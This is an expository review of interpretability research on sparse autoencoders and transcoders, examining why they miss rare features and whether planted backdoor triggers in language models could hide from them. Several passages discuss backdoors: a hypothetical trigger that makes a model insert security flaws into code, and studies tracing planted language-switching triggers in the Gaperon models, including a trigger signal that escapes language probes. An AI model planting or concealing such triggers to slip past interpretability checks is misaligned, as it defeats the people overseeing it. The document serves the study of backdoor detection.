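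Cao and colleagues also show how easily a method can find false parent-child pairs. In one dictionary, a latent with no clear meaning fired on about 20% of tokens. It looked like the parent of many unrelated latents only because it was nearly always active when they were. In another, a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" looked like the child of a latent for times of day, which fired only weakly on those words. They therefore also require the parent's column to point partly in the direction of the child's concept. They estimate that direction by training a probe on the tokens where the child fires, so a very rare latent would provide few examples.

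The training procedure is not designed for very rare features. It counts a specific latent as dead if the latent has not fired for 10 million tokens, and may then move it to another parent, favouring parents whose inputs have the largest total error. A latent for a trigger that appears once in a billion tokens would nearly always count as dead. The trigger would also cause far too little error under the date latent to make the procedure move a replacement there.

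Martin-Linares and Ling try to make dictionaries more consistent by carrying useful latents from one training run to the next. After seven rounds with a 65,000-latent Matryoshka SAE, they had a core of 197 latents selected in both of the last two rounds. They rank latents by a high percentile, such as the 99th, of their contribution to the network's predictions across tokens. At the 99th percentile, any latent that fires on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens scores zero, however much it affects predictions when it fires.

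## What sparse autoencoders and transcoders leave unexplained

When no latent tracks a rare feature, the feature's contribution to an activation goes into the reconstruction error. One such feature adds almost nothing to the average error, but there may be a great many of them. If a network had a billion equally strong features, roughly the number in Olah's estimate, and their frequencies followed Zipf's law, a dictionary that had learned the million most common would still miss about a third of the features' total squared strength.

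A large enough dictionary would remove this kind of error. However, Gao and colleagues fitted curves to their SAEs' error, and the best fit levels off above zero as the dictionary grows. They suggested that activations may contain denser structure, such as random noise, that a sparse dictionary cannot reproduce.

### The predictable part of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the error of existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 into two parts. For each SAE, they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation:

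$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{n}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

An example shows why this split is informative. If an SAE reproduces an activation perfectly except in a few dimensions, where it misses every feature, the error is the part of the activation in those dimensions. A matrix can pick out that part exactly, so the nonlinear error is zero.

Engels and colleagues fitted the matrix on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and tested it on the rest. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and explained less for wider dictionaries. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, and a weighted sum of the activation's entries explained 70% to 95% of its variance. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the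 activation, so the predictions do more than correct for the reconstructions being too short.

In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, wider dictionaries had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues conclude that the features a wider dictionary adds were previously part of the linear error. In other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width, though there were too few SAEs to be sure.

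The nonlinear part also looked less like a sum of features. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, 59% of the variance in the nonlinear error remained unexplained, against 54% for the linear error. Descriptions of the latents trained on nonlinear error were also about 5 percentage points worse at predicting when those latents fire. These differences are small. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

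Encoder mistakes explain little of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept the same dictionary but chose the latent values for each activation with a slower, more accurate search. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

They also tested how well a small SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by one constant for all tokens, predicted a larger SAE's error on the same token. The predictions were good, though they became less accurate as the difference in size grew. Larger SAEs therefore mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

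### How well rare features fit these results

Rare features explain the linear part of the error fairly well. The linear part shrinks as dictionaries grow, and Engels and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that dictionaries learn features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in an order that depends on how often these occur.

The token-by-token comparison fits this explanation less well. If the dictionary were missing only one feature for most poorly reconstructed tokens, widening it would fix some of those tokens completely and leave the rest unchanged. Their errors would more plausibly shrink together if the dictionary were missing many features for each token, as it might be for a token in a highly technical passage.

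The constant nonlinear error seems to count against rare features, but the linear prediction nearly always misses a very rare one. Suppose an SAE misses a feature of strength $m$ that is active on a small share $p$ of tokens. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance that everything else in the activation contributes along the feature's direction. The best linear prediction explains a share of the resulting error equal to

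$$\frac{p\,m^2}{p\,m^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If a feature has a strength of 4, and activations have length 28 with variance spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, this share is about 46% when the feature is found on 1% of tokens. It is less than 0.01% when the feature is found on one token in a million. The same matrix applies to every token, and on nearly all tokens the activation's component along this direction comes from something other than the feature.

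Almost all the error from a very rare missing feature therefore counts as nonlinear. The constant part could include many features too rare for any of these dictionaries to learn. Engels and colleagues trained their SAE for the nonlinear error on about 100 million tokens, so it would have missed such features too. Their sample of 247,000 activations is also too small to settle the question, since a feature that appears once per million tokens has only about a 22% chance of appearing in it.

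### Curved features

Some of the error may be unrelated to rarity. An SAE assumes that each feature is one direction with a varying strength, but some concepts need several dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges days of the week in a circle and colours on a curved surface. Researchers call these curved sets of points manifolds. When the team moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

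An SAE can represent a circle with a few latents that together span its plane, or tile it with many latents that each cover a short arc. The $L_1$ penalty favours tiling because it lowers the sum of the latents' values. On a circle of radius 1, four latents at right angles reproduce every point exactly, with values that sum to 1.27 on average. The average falls to 1.05 with eight evenly spaced latents and to 1.01 with sixteen.

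These savings are small but can still exceed the benefit of learning a rare feature. In an invented example, the circle is present on 1% of tokens and the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.1. The sixteenth latent on the circle lowers the average loss by about 1.8 millionths. A latent for an on/off feature of strength 1 that appears once per million tokens lowers the loss by 0.9 millionths. The SAE therefore reaches a lower loss by adding a sixteenth latent to the circle than by learning the rare feature.

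Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this competition into a general model. Feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and with $n_i$ latents it still causes a loss $L_i(n_i)$. The SAE has $N$ latents and distributes them to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

If every feature is simply on or off, the dictionary again learns the $N$ most common ones. For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss falls gradually, as $n_i^{-\beta}$, and that frequencies fall with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In the best distribution, one more latent has to reduce the loss equally wherever it goes. This gives

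$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of all latents as the dictionary grows, and this number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and $\beta$ was far smaller. With a dictionary of 100 million latents, only 3 million features had at least one latent.

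Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs are in this situation, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent 1, then $\alpha$ is zero and $\beta$ cannot be smaller than $\alpha$. The shape of the manifold also matters. When the points in Michaud and colleagues' artificial data also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile the manifold, and extra latents soon stopped helping.

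Bhalla and colleagues report that SAEs for language models usually combine the two solutions badly, with many redundant latents, some of which respond to one region and others to several. In artificial data with 128 dimensions and 512 latents, the cleanest representations had about four active latents per input, and individual latents became less specific when more were active. They argue that the many equally good ways to tile the same curve could also explain why dictionaries trained from different random starts disagree.

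Manifolds do not fully explain the nonlinear error either. If the error arose because an SAE had too few latents to cover a curve, adding more should reduce it, but it stays constant. Bhalla and colleagues also point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must have preserved their geometry, even if its latents are hard to interpret. Engels and colleagues suggest that part of the error may consist of nonlinear combinations of features, which more latents might never remove.

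Rare features and manifolds are compatible explanations, because a dictionary can run out of latents for rare features by using many of them to tile manifolds. Tiling also produces latents that fire rarely without representing a rare feature, since each covers only a small part of a common manifold.

### Replacing an MLP layer

A transcoder's error is the part of a computation that it leaves unexplained. To replace an MLP layer, researchers give the transcoder the layer's input and add its prediction to the residual stream instead of the layer's output.

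Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLP layers of a model together with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell}$ is the list of latent values at layer $\ell$, the predicted MLP output at that layer is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

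A single latent can represent a feature that several layers build up in the original model, which makes the circuits shorter. The attention layers keep running as before. An error in an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, so errors can accumulate.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents. When it replaced all the MLP layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the easy ones, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

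To study one prompt, they correct the remaining errors by hand. At each layer and token, they record the difference between the true MLP output and the predicted one,

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell},$$

and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalization steps at the values they had on that prompt. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This is true by construction, however poor the transcoder is.

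An attribution graph of this corrected model shows how the parts of the computation contribute to the output. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt tokens, the candidate outputs and the recorded errors. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. An error node can have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows the error's effects but not its causes.

If a prompt contains a trigger for which the transcoder has no latent, the trigger's effect would pass through error nodes in the attribution graph. A large contribution from these nodes would be a sign that something is missing, but someone would see it only after running that prompt, because each graph contains only the errors made on its own prompt. The graphs also don't explain why attention moved information from one token to another, because the attention patterns are fixed.

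### Matching outputs with a different mechanism

A transcoder can have low error without computing its outputs in the same way as the network. Olah (2025) demonstrates this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with a component that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the direct solution, with two latents per input. The note is informal, and Olah asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

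Olah then made one input, with a 1 in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that fires on this input and produces the whole output. The latents for the three individual places changed so that they no longer fired on it. The component itself doesn't treat this input specially, but the sparsity penalty is smaller for one active latent than for three, so training favors memorizing the input. How strongly the transcoder memorized it depended on the penalty's strength multiplied by the frequency of repetition.

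An invented version with two non-negative inputs illustrates how such a transcoder can fail. The component returns $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged, and the transcoder has three latents:

$$A = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad B = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad C = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The transcoder outputs $A + C$ for the first input and $B + C$ for the second. If, in the training data, either only one input is active, with a value of at most 1, or both equal 1, the transcoder is always right and never uses more than one latent. But when both inputs are 0.5, all three latents and both outputs are zero, an error that no test on the training distribution would reveal.

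A transcoder can also miss something the network does on rare inputs. Adding a neuron to an MLP layer does not change the layer's outputs on the transcoder's training text if the neuron's threshold is so high that it stays at zero on every token. Whatever the neuron does when it fires, training from the same initialization therefore produces the same transcoder, with the same score on every test that leaves the neuron inactive.

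Olah proposes comparing how the transcoder's and the component's outputs respond to small changes in the input, as well as the outputs themselves. The matrix of these responses is the Jacobian, and penalizing differences between the two Jacobians mostly removed the memorizing latent in the toy model. In the two-input example, comparing Jacobians would expose the problem where both inputs are 1, because a small change in $x_1$ alters both of the transcoder's outputs but only one of the component's. However, it would not expose the high-threshold neuron, whose response to small changes is also zero on the training text. Olah also expects superposition to blur the Jacobian, so a perfect match would not be desirable in a real model.

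Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to learn a mechanism that differs from the original model's, because an early latent can write directly to a much later layer. In a toy model with a known logical computation, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps while still matching the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues recognise the general risk and test their graphs by changing latents in the original model. For the prompts they studied, the effects were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

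### Interference weights

One could look for an unknown trigger by reading the connections between latents directly. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that part of each connection depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. A connection from a trigger latent to a harmful behaviour would then be visible even if nobody had ever run the model on the trigger.

Superposition makes these connections hard to read. With three arrows in a plane, for instance, the overlaps connect each feature to the other two features' readings as well as its own. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these unwanted connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained two toy networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starts. The useful connections were positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to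 those in the other. In a more complicated toy model, useful connections and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. They used a transcoder for its MLP layer and calculated the connections between tokens, latents and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promoted the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight could only make predictions worse, but it usually had little effect because other parts of the model outweighed it.

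Turner and colleagues then scored each weight by how much removing it would change the model's predictions, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms. Nearly all the weights with the largest effects were helpful. But about half of a random sample of weights helped at least slightly on average, so researchers would still have tens of millions of weights to interpret even in this tiny model.

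The averaging is a problem for rare triggers. Consider a weight that changes the prediction by one nat on a trigger that appears once per billion tokens, and has no effect otherwise. Its true average effect is one billionth of a nat, above the cut-off of about 0.13 billionths for removing 70% of the weights. But a sample of 537 million tokens has a 58% chance of not containing the trigger. The weight's score would then be zero, and it would be among the first removed.

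Olah and colleagues think that interference weights can probably be ignored when looking for misaligned behaviour, but they are not fully convinced and ask for serious scrutiny of the idea. The idea is more plausible for triggers planted during training, because their connections would lower the loss on the poisoned data. An accidental trigger could work through interference. Interference is also a hypothesized cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a network fail in unexpected ways.

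### Random baselines

Researchers usually judge SAEs for language models by benchmark scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an SAE can score well without learning the right features.

The first experiment used artificial activations containing 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. Feature frequencies ranged from about 6% to 3 in a million. Four SAE designs were tested, each with 3,200 latents, and all explained about 71% of the variance. The JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, while the TopK SAE recovered 43%.

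Such different dictionaries can get the same score because some features are active much more often than others. In this data, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times any feature is active. The least common 57% account for only about 1.4%, so explained variance would hardly change if a dictionary missed all of them. Rarity was not the only obstacle, because the same three designs recovered almost none of the features even when all were equally common, while TopK recovered 99.9%. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, there is also much more interference than in a typical language model.

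Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with versions whose training was restricted. One version froze its decoder columns at random directions, and another froze its encoder directions at random. A third, "soft-frozen" version could adjust its decoder columns, but only while each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives BatchTopK results, except for explained variance, which comes from JumpReLU SAEs.

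| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The most striking result is that a dictionary of random directions did as well as a trained one at detecting concepts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a common concept by chance.

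The soft-frozen results are less damaging to SAEs than they look. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal about the features. The versions with fully frozen parts, which are a cleaner test, did clearly worse at reconstruction and at changing single facts.

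Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs. They did not test transcoders and do not claim that transcoders would show the same gaps.

Even a dictionary that clearly beat these baselines might have learned few rare features. The detection test uses common concepts, such as sentiment, language and news topic. To measure how accurate the descriptions were, Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 random latents and left out any that fired on fewer than one token in a million. That rule would exclude a latent that had correctly learned to fire on something rarer.

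## Can one component have an ordinary role and a rare one?

Many components have several common roles. There is less evidence about rare roles, and it comes mainly from two studies of models with planted triggers. Gaps in a dictionary would matter less if every component had only one role, because we could then tell what a component does on a trigger from what it does on ordinary text.

### Three ways to take part in a trigger

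A description of a component usually covers which inputs activate it and what it then adds to the residual stream. Suppose the phrase "violet harbour" triggers a planted behaviour. A component could help produce that behaviour in three ways.

A component that seems to have a rare role may be performing its usual operation on an unusual input. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. If a prompt contains "violet harbour" followed by a password, and later "violet harbour" again, the head copies the password as it would copy anything else. The usual description of the head is correct here too, although nobody had tested it on this input.

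The trigger may instead use the component's ordinary output. Suppose a head normally writes a signal that makes later layers produce French words, and an earlier component activates this head when "violet harbour" appears in an English text. The head still writes its usual signal, so the description of its output is correct, but the list of inputs that activate it is missing the trigger.

The component may instead have an unrelated second function. A head that ordinarily measures the length of a line might also write a direction that makes the model insert a security flaw into code, but only on "violet harbour". Studying the head's ordinary role would not reveal this. Only this kind of second function is a hidden role in the strict sense.

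A borrowed output still requires something new elsewhere in the network, because some component has to detect the trigger. That component may be performing its usual operation or may have a second function, so after finding a borrowed output we still have to ask the same question about an earlier layer.

Whether a behaviour counts as a second function also depends on how broadly the component's description is worded. In an online discussion, Chris Olah gave the example of a neuron that seems to detect golden retrievers but actually detects floppy ears on several breeds. The first description was wrong, but the neuron has only one function. Neuronpedia, a website that displays latents with the text that activates them, lists two machine-written descriptions of one latent in GPT-2 Small. One is "Hebrew text", and the other covers non-Latin scripts, particularly Arabic letters. If the latent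 fired on an Arabic word, that would be a second function under the narrow description but ordinary behaviour under the broad one. Researchers can therefore test a description fairly only if they fix its wording before they see the trigger.

### What a clean sample can exclude

Suppose a component behaves as described except on one token in 10 million, where its output has 100 times the ordinary variance (about ten times the ordinary size). If $p$ is the frequency of such tokens and $\sigma^2$ the ordinary variance, the rare role accounts for this share of the total:

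$$\frac{100\,p\,\sigma^2}{(1-p)\,\sigma^2 + 100\,p\,\sigma^2} \approx 100\,p = 10^{-5}$$

That is one part in 100,000, so a description that covered the ordinary role perfectly and missed the rare one completely would explain 99.999% of the variance. Real explanations fall far short of this. The fully trained SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison left 15% unexplained. The rare output would have to be more than 300 times the ordinary size to make up 1% of the variance.

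Looking at a component's strongest examples is more sensitive, because an output ten times the ordinary size would probably top the list, but only if the sample contains it. Neuronpedia's page for the latent above draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A sample of that size has a 73% chance of missing something that occurs once in 10 million tokens. Even if the sample contains the rare output, it may not reach the top of the list if it is no larger than ordinary ones.

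When researchers see no instance in $N$ independent tokens, they can still put a limit on the frequency. The probability of a clean sample is $(1-p)^N$, or approximately $e^{-pN}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

At any higher frequency, a clean sample would have less than a 5% chance, so the limit holds with 95% confidence.

| Tokens examined without a sighting | Limit on the frequency | Occurrences still possible in a billion tokens of use |
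|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 3.1 million (the Neuronpedia page) | 0.95 per million | 950 |
| 537 million (Turner and colleagues' sample) | 5.6 per billion | 5.6 |
| 3 billion | 1 per billion | 1 |

The rare role could therefore be absent from a million tokens and still occur 3,000 times in a billion tokens of use. These figures also assume that someone would recognise the rare role on sight.

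Tokens from the same passage are not independent, which weakens the limit. If a trigger is either present or absent in a whole prompt, the Neuronpedia sample amounts to 24,576 observations, which rule out only triggers found in more than about one prompt in 8,000. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the text people will give the model, but anyone who knows a planted trigger can type it, however rare it is in ordinary text.

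A component's weights determine its response to every possible input, so examining them could in principle rule out a rare role that no sample of inputs would reveal. But interference makes the weights hard to interpret, as Turner and colleagues found even in a one-layer model.

### Neurons whose apparent meaning changed

Descriptions can fail even when no rare inputs are involved. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, an older language model whose last layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers. The paper calls each number a neuron, although it is an entry of the activation, not of the longer list inside an MLP.

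The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were all about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the strongest examples suggested a third meaning. A description based on only one of these collections would have been clear but wrong.

The researchers repeated this for other neurons, using four text collections with 624,712 sentences in total. Two annotators looked at lists of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's strongest examples or a random selection. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the lists of strongest examples, compared with 14% of the random lists. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

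Random directions in the activation space behaved the same way, so this result is weaker evidence for second functions than it appears. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions. Training did not give random directions a function, so the patterns must come at least partly from the texts and the shape of the space. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that each collection of texts occupies its own region, and that similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction within a region therefore tend to resemble each other, and a different collection produces a different set of sentences.

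The argument about rare roles assumes that researchers have described the ordinary role correctly, and the experiment undermines that assumption. It does not establish that neuron 221 has three functions, and none of the patterns was rare.

A more varied text collection helps, within limits. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one specific next token, using examples from the Pile, a mixture of many smaller collections. The strongest examples for each neuron and its associated attention head came from at least two of these collections, so the descriptions are less likely to reflect only one kind of text. But the paper leaves weaker activations to future work, and a feature can be present in them. Bricken and colleagues found that most of the properties in their dictionary, including Hebrew text, cannot be seen in the activations of single neurons.

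### Attention heads with several functions

The evidence that one component can have unrelated functions is better for attention heads. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* reported a head that did different things in different parts of the same prompt. Janiak and colleagues (2023) then examined this head on 5,000 prompts of web text and code. *Gated Attention Blocks* cites them for the finding that a head's function can change with the token and its context.

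Three of the head's functions were tested by making it attend only to the start of the text at one chosen token. On prompts that called for copying an earlier sequence, blocking the head in this way reduced the accuracy of the model's top prediction from 93% to 25%. Accuracy fell from 100% to 4% on prompts about code indentation, and from 100% to 80% on prompts where the head attends to the preceding tokens. Blocking the head at other tokens in the same prompts had little effect. Describing this head as an induction head would have been accurate for some prompts but would have missed functions that the model relies on just as heavily.

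Olah thinks this is not typical of induction heads. In the same comment as the golden retriever example, he wrote that most are at least primarily induction heads, based on an informal look at many random examples. He added that it is hard to tell whether a component has only one function or a strong main function and slight additional ones, and that induction heads may well have slight additional functions. He says that one main function is good enough for most research. For a trigger, however, the slight additional function matters most, and random examples would not show it.

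*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had shown that an early attention head helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad sample of text, the same head also connects the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776", and the parts of split words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's activations form a separate cluster for each function, and the three functions cover most of the examples the researchers saw.

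These functions are unrelated but common, which is why a broad sample revealed them. The detail about years is more relevant to rare roles. From the examples, the head appeared to connect the parts of every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the examples nor an analysis of the features involved had revealed this cut-off.

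Luger and colleagues also found a head that seemed to have several functions but probably has one. It was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, yet none of its strongest examples contained such questions. On other text, it picks out the earlier content that the model is about to repeat. They think answering multiple-choice questions is an instance of this general operation, though they are not fully convinced. If they are right, the head is performing its usual operation on an input that is uncommon in ordinary text.

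An attention head can take on a second, unrelated function more easily than a neuron can, because it can write unrelated results along different directions by itself. A neuron always writes along the same direction and varies only the amount, so if it responds to two unrelated inputs, later layers need other neurons to tell those inputs apart. (Luger and colleagues call any reliance on other neurons superposition, which is a wider use of the word than storing more features than dimensions.) *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* adds that several heads may also share one computation, and that in language models it is hard to tell which of these is happening because nobody knows the true features.

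### Small circuits of neurons

Even if a few neurons are enough to produce a behaviour, it doesn't follow that they exist for that behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports such small circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. The model was given phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" and had to choose between "has" and "have" as the next word.

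To test a circuit $C$, they kept its neurons as they were and set all the other neurons to their average values. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb form, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone produces the full preference. About 200 neurons came close to this, and averaging out those same neurons removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller.

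In a second experiment, the researchers traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons in six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Scaling the neurons' values changed the model's top answer as expected for five of the groups. On most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

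These results show that one behaviour needs few neurons, but every test used sentences of one kind, so they leave open whether each neuron also serves many other behaviours. A neuron with a second function would score the same if none of those sentences activated that function. When Olah looked only at arithmetic problems, he found components that seemed to be part of the mechanism for arithmetic, but on the full range of text they were doing other things, often as their main function. The work by Arora and colleagues therefore does not favour any of the three ways a component could take part in a trigger, though it suggests that a trigger circuit could be small enough to trace once someone knows the trigger.

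### Do planted triggers reuse language heads?

Researchers can study a known trigger in the Gaperon models, which are open French and English language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their makers planted two harmless triggers during pre-training, each a sequence of three Latin words. One switches the model's output from English to French and the other from English to German. Researchers have also trained SAEs on these models. Three of the models' makers co-wrote both studies of the trigger mechanism.

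Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the heads that matter for a trigger are the heads that ordinarily determine the output language. They used activation patching, which transfers an internal result from one run of the model to another and measures how the output changes. For an English text $\tilde{x}$ that ends with a fake trigger, they replaced a head's output with its average output after the real trigger, $\bar{a}$, and recorded the change

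$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \tilde{x},\ \text{head output} \leftarrow \bar{a}) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $y$ is the first token of the French or German continuation. The fake triggers were also Latin, with the same number of tokens in each word, so a large $\Delta$ should reflect the trigger itself and not just the presence of Latin. The test texts were 1,000 English passages, with machine translations.

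To find the ordinary language heads, they repeated the procedure without any trigger. This time they transferred a head's average output on French text to a run on English text, and likewise for German, Italian and Spanish. They then compared the ten strongest heads from each experiment using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. With $X$ shared heads, this is

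$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}.$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and the two trigger languages, so the two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. In the 8B model, they shared five for French and six for German. If both lists were drawn at random from that model's 1,024 heads, they would share five or more less than once in a million draws. Even three shared heads would occur only about once in 13,000 draws.

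That calculation treats every head as equally likely to appear on either list. But both experiments measure how much a head raises the probability of the same French or German token, so heads that strongly affect the output in general could score highly in both. Comparing these lists with the heads for an unrelated task would be a stricter test.

Lasnier and colleagues also compared what a shared head writes in the two situations, which partly addresses this concern. For one shared head in each model, the average output after the trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80 with the average output on ordinary text in the same language, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Similarities between the two languages were much closer to zero, so the head does write something specific to French after the French trigger. But a similarity of 0.37 means only 14% of the output's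 squared length lies along the ordinary direction, and a similarity of 0.80 means 64% does. The rest may depend on the surrounding text or on something specific to the trigger.

Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder for the model to predict, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that the models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it.

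The results support the idea that the trigger borrows an existing output. The shared heads ordinarily signal the language of the text, and after the trigger they signal the language it calls for. The evidence is stronger for German than for French. Lasnier and colleagues go further, suggesting that triggers do not form new circuits, but the overlap between trigger heads and language heads cannot establish that. Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the strongest language heads, and the study does not determine what those heads do on ordinary text. The network also needs some way to recognise three particular Latin words. In a separate patching experiment, information about the trigger appeared within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, well before most of the language heads.

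### The route of the French trigger

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8B model from beginning to end. They measured the average score that the model gives to a set of French tokens, minus the average for a set of English ones. Let $D$ be this difference. They ran the model on 100 prompts with the trigger, ran it again with noise in place of the trigger, and then restored one internal result at a time from the triggered run:

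$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{trigger}} - D_{\text{noise}}} \times 100\%$$

A recovery of 100% means that the restored result brings back the whole effect.

In the first stage, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's nine tokens into the activation at its last token. No head contributes more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together contribute 20% to 25%. Token order within each word matters, but word order has little effect. Five of the six word orders worked as triggers at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, the complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. The researchers infer that the heads first assemble each word and then add the three words together.

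The signal then stays at that one position through the middle layers. Replacing the activation there, at any layer, removed nearly all of the effect. Yet probes trained to distinguish French from English text classified the activation as English through much of this range, most clearly in layers 17 to 26. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace at right angles to the model's ordinary direction for French, so a search for signs of French would miss it.

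In the last stage, the final layer's MLP turns the signal into French words. Restoring its output alone recovered about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 accounted for another 22%, though this varied a lot between prompts. The role of that attention remains unclear.

The claim that the trigger direction is perpendicular to the French direction is weaker than it sounds, as the researchers partly acknowledge. When they calculated a French direction from pairs of translated sentences, different pairs gave inconsistent directions after the first few layers. The layers where the trigger is hardest to detect therefore had no stable French direction to compare with the trigger direction. The researchers also trained each probe on only 30 pairs of sentences. A linear probe can nearly always separate 60 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever distinguishes them, so each probe may have learned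 a difference that the model does not use.

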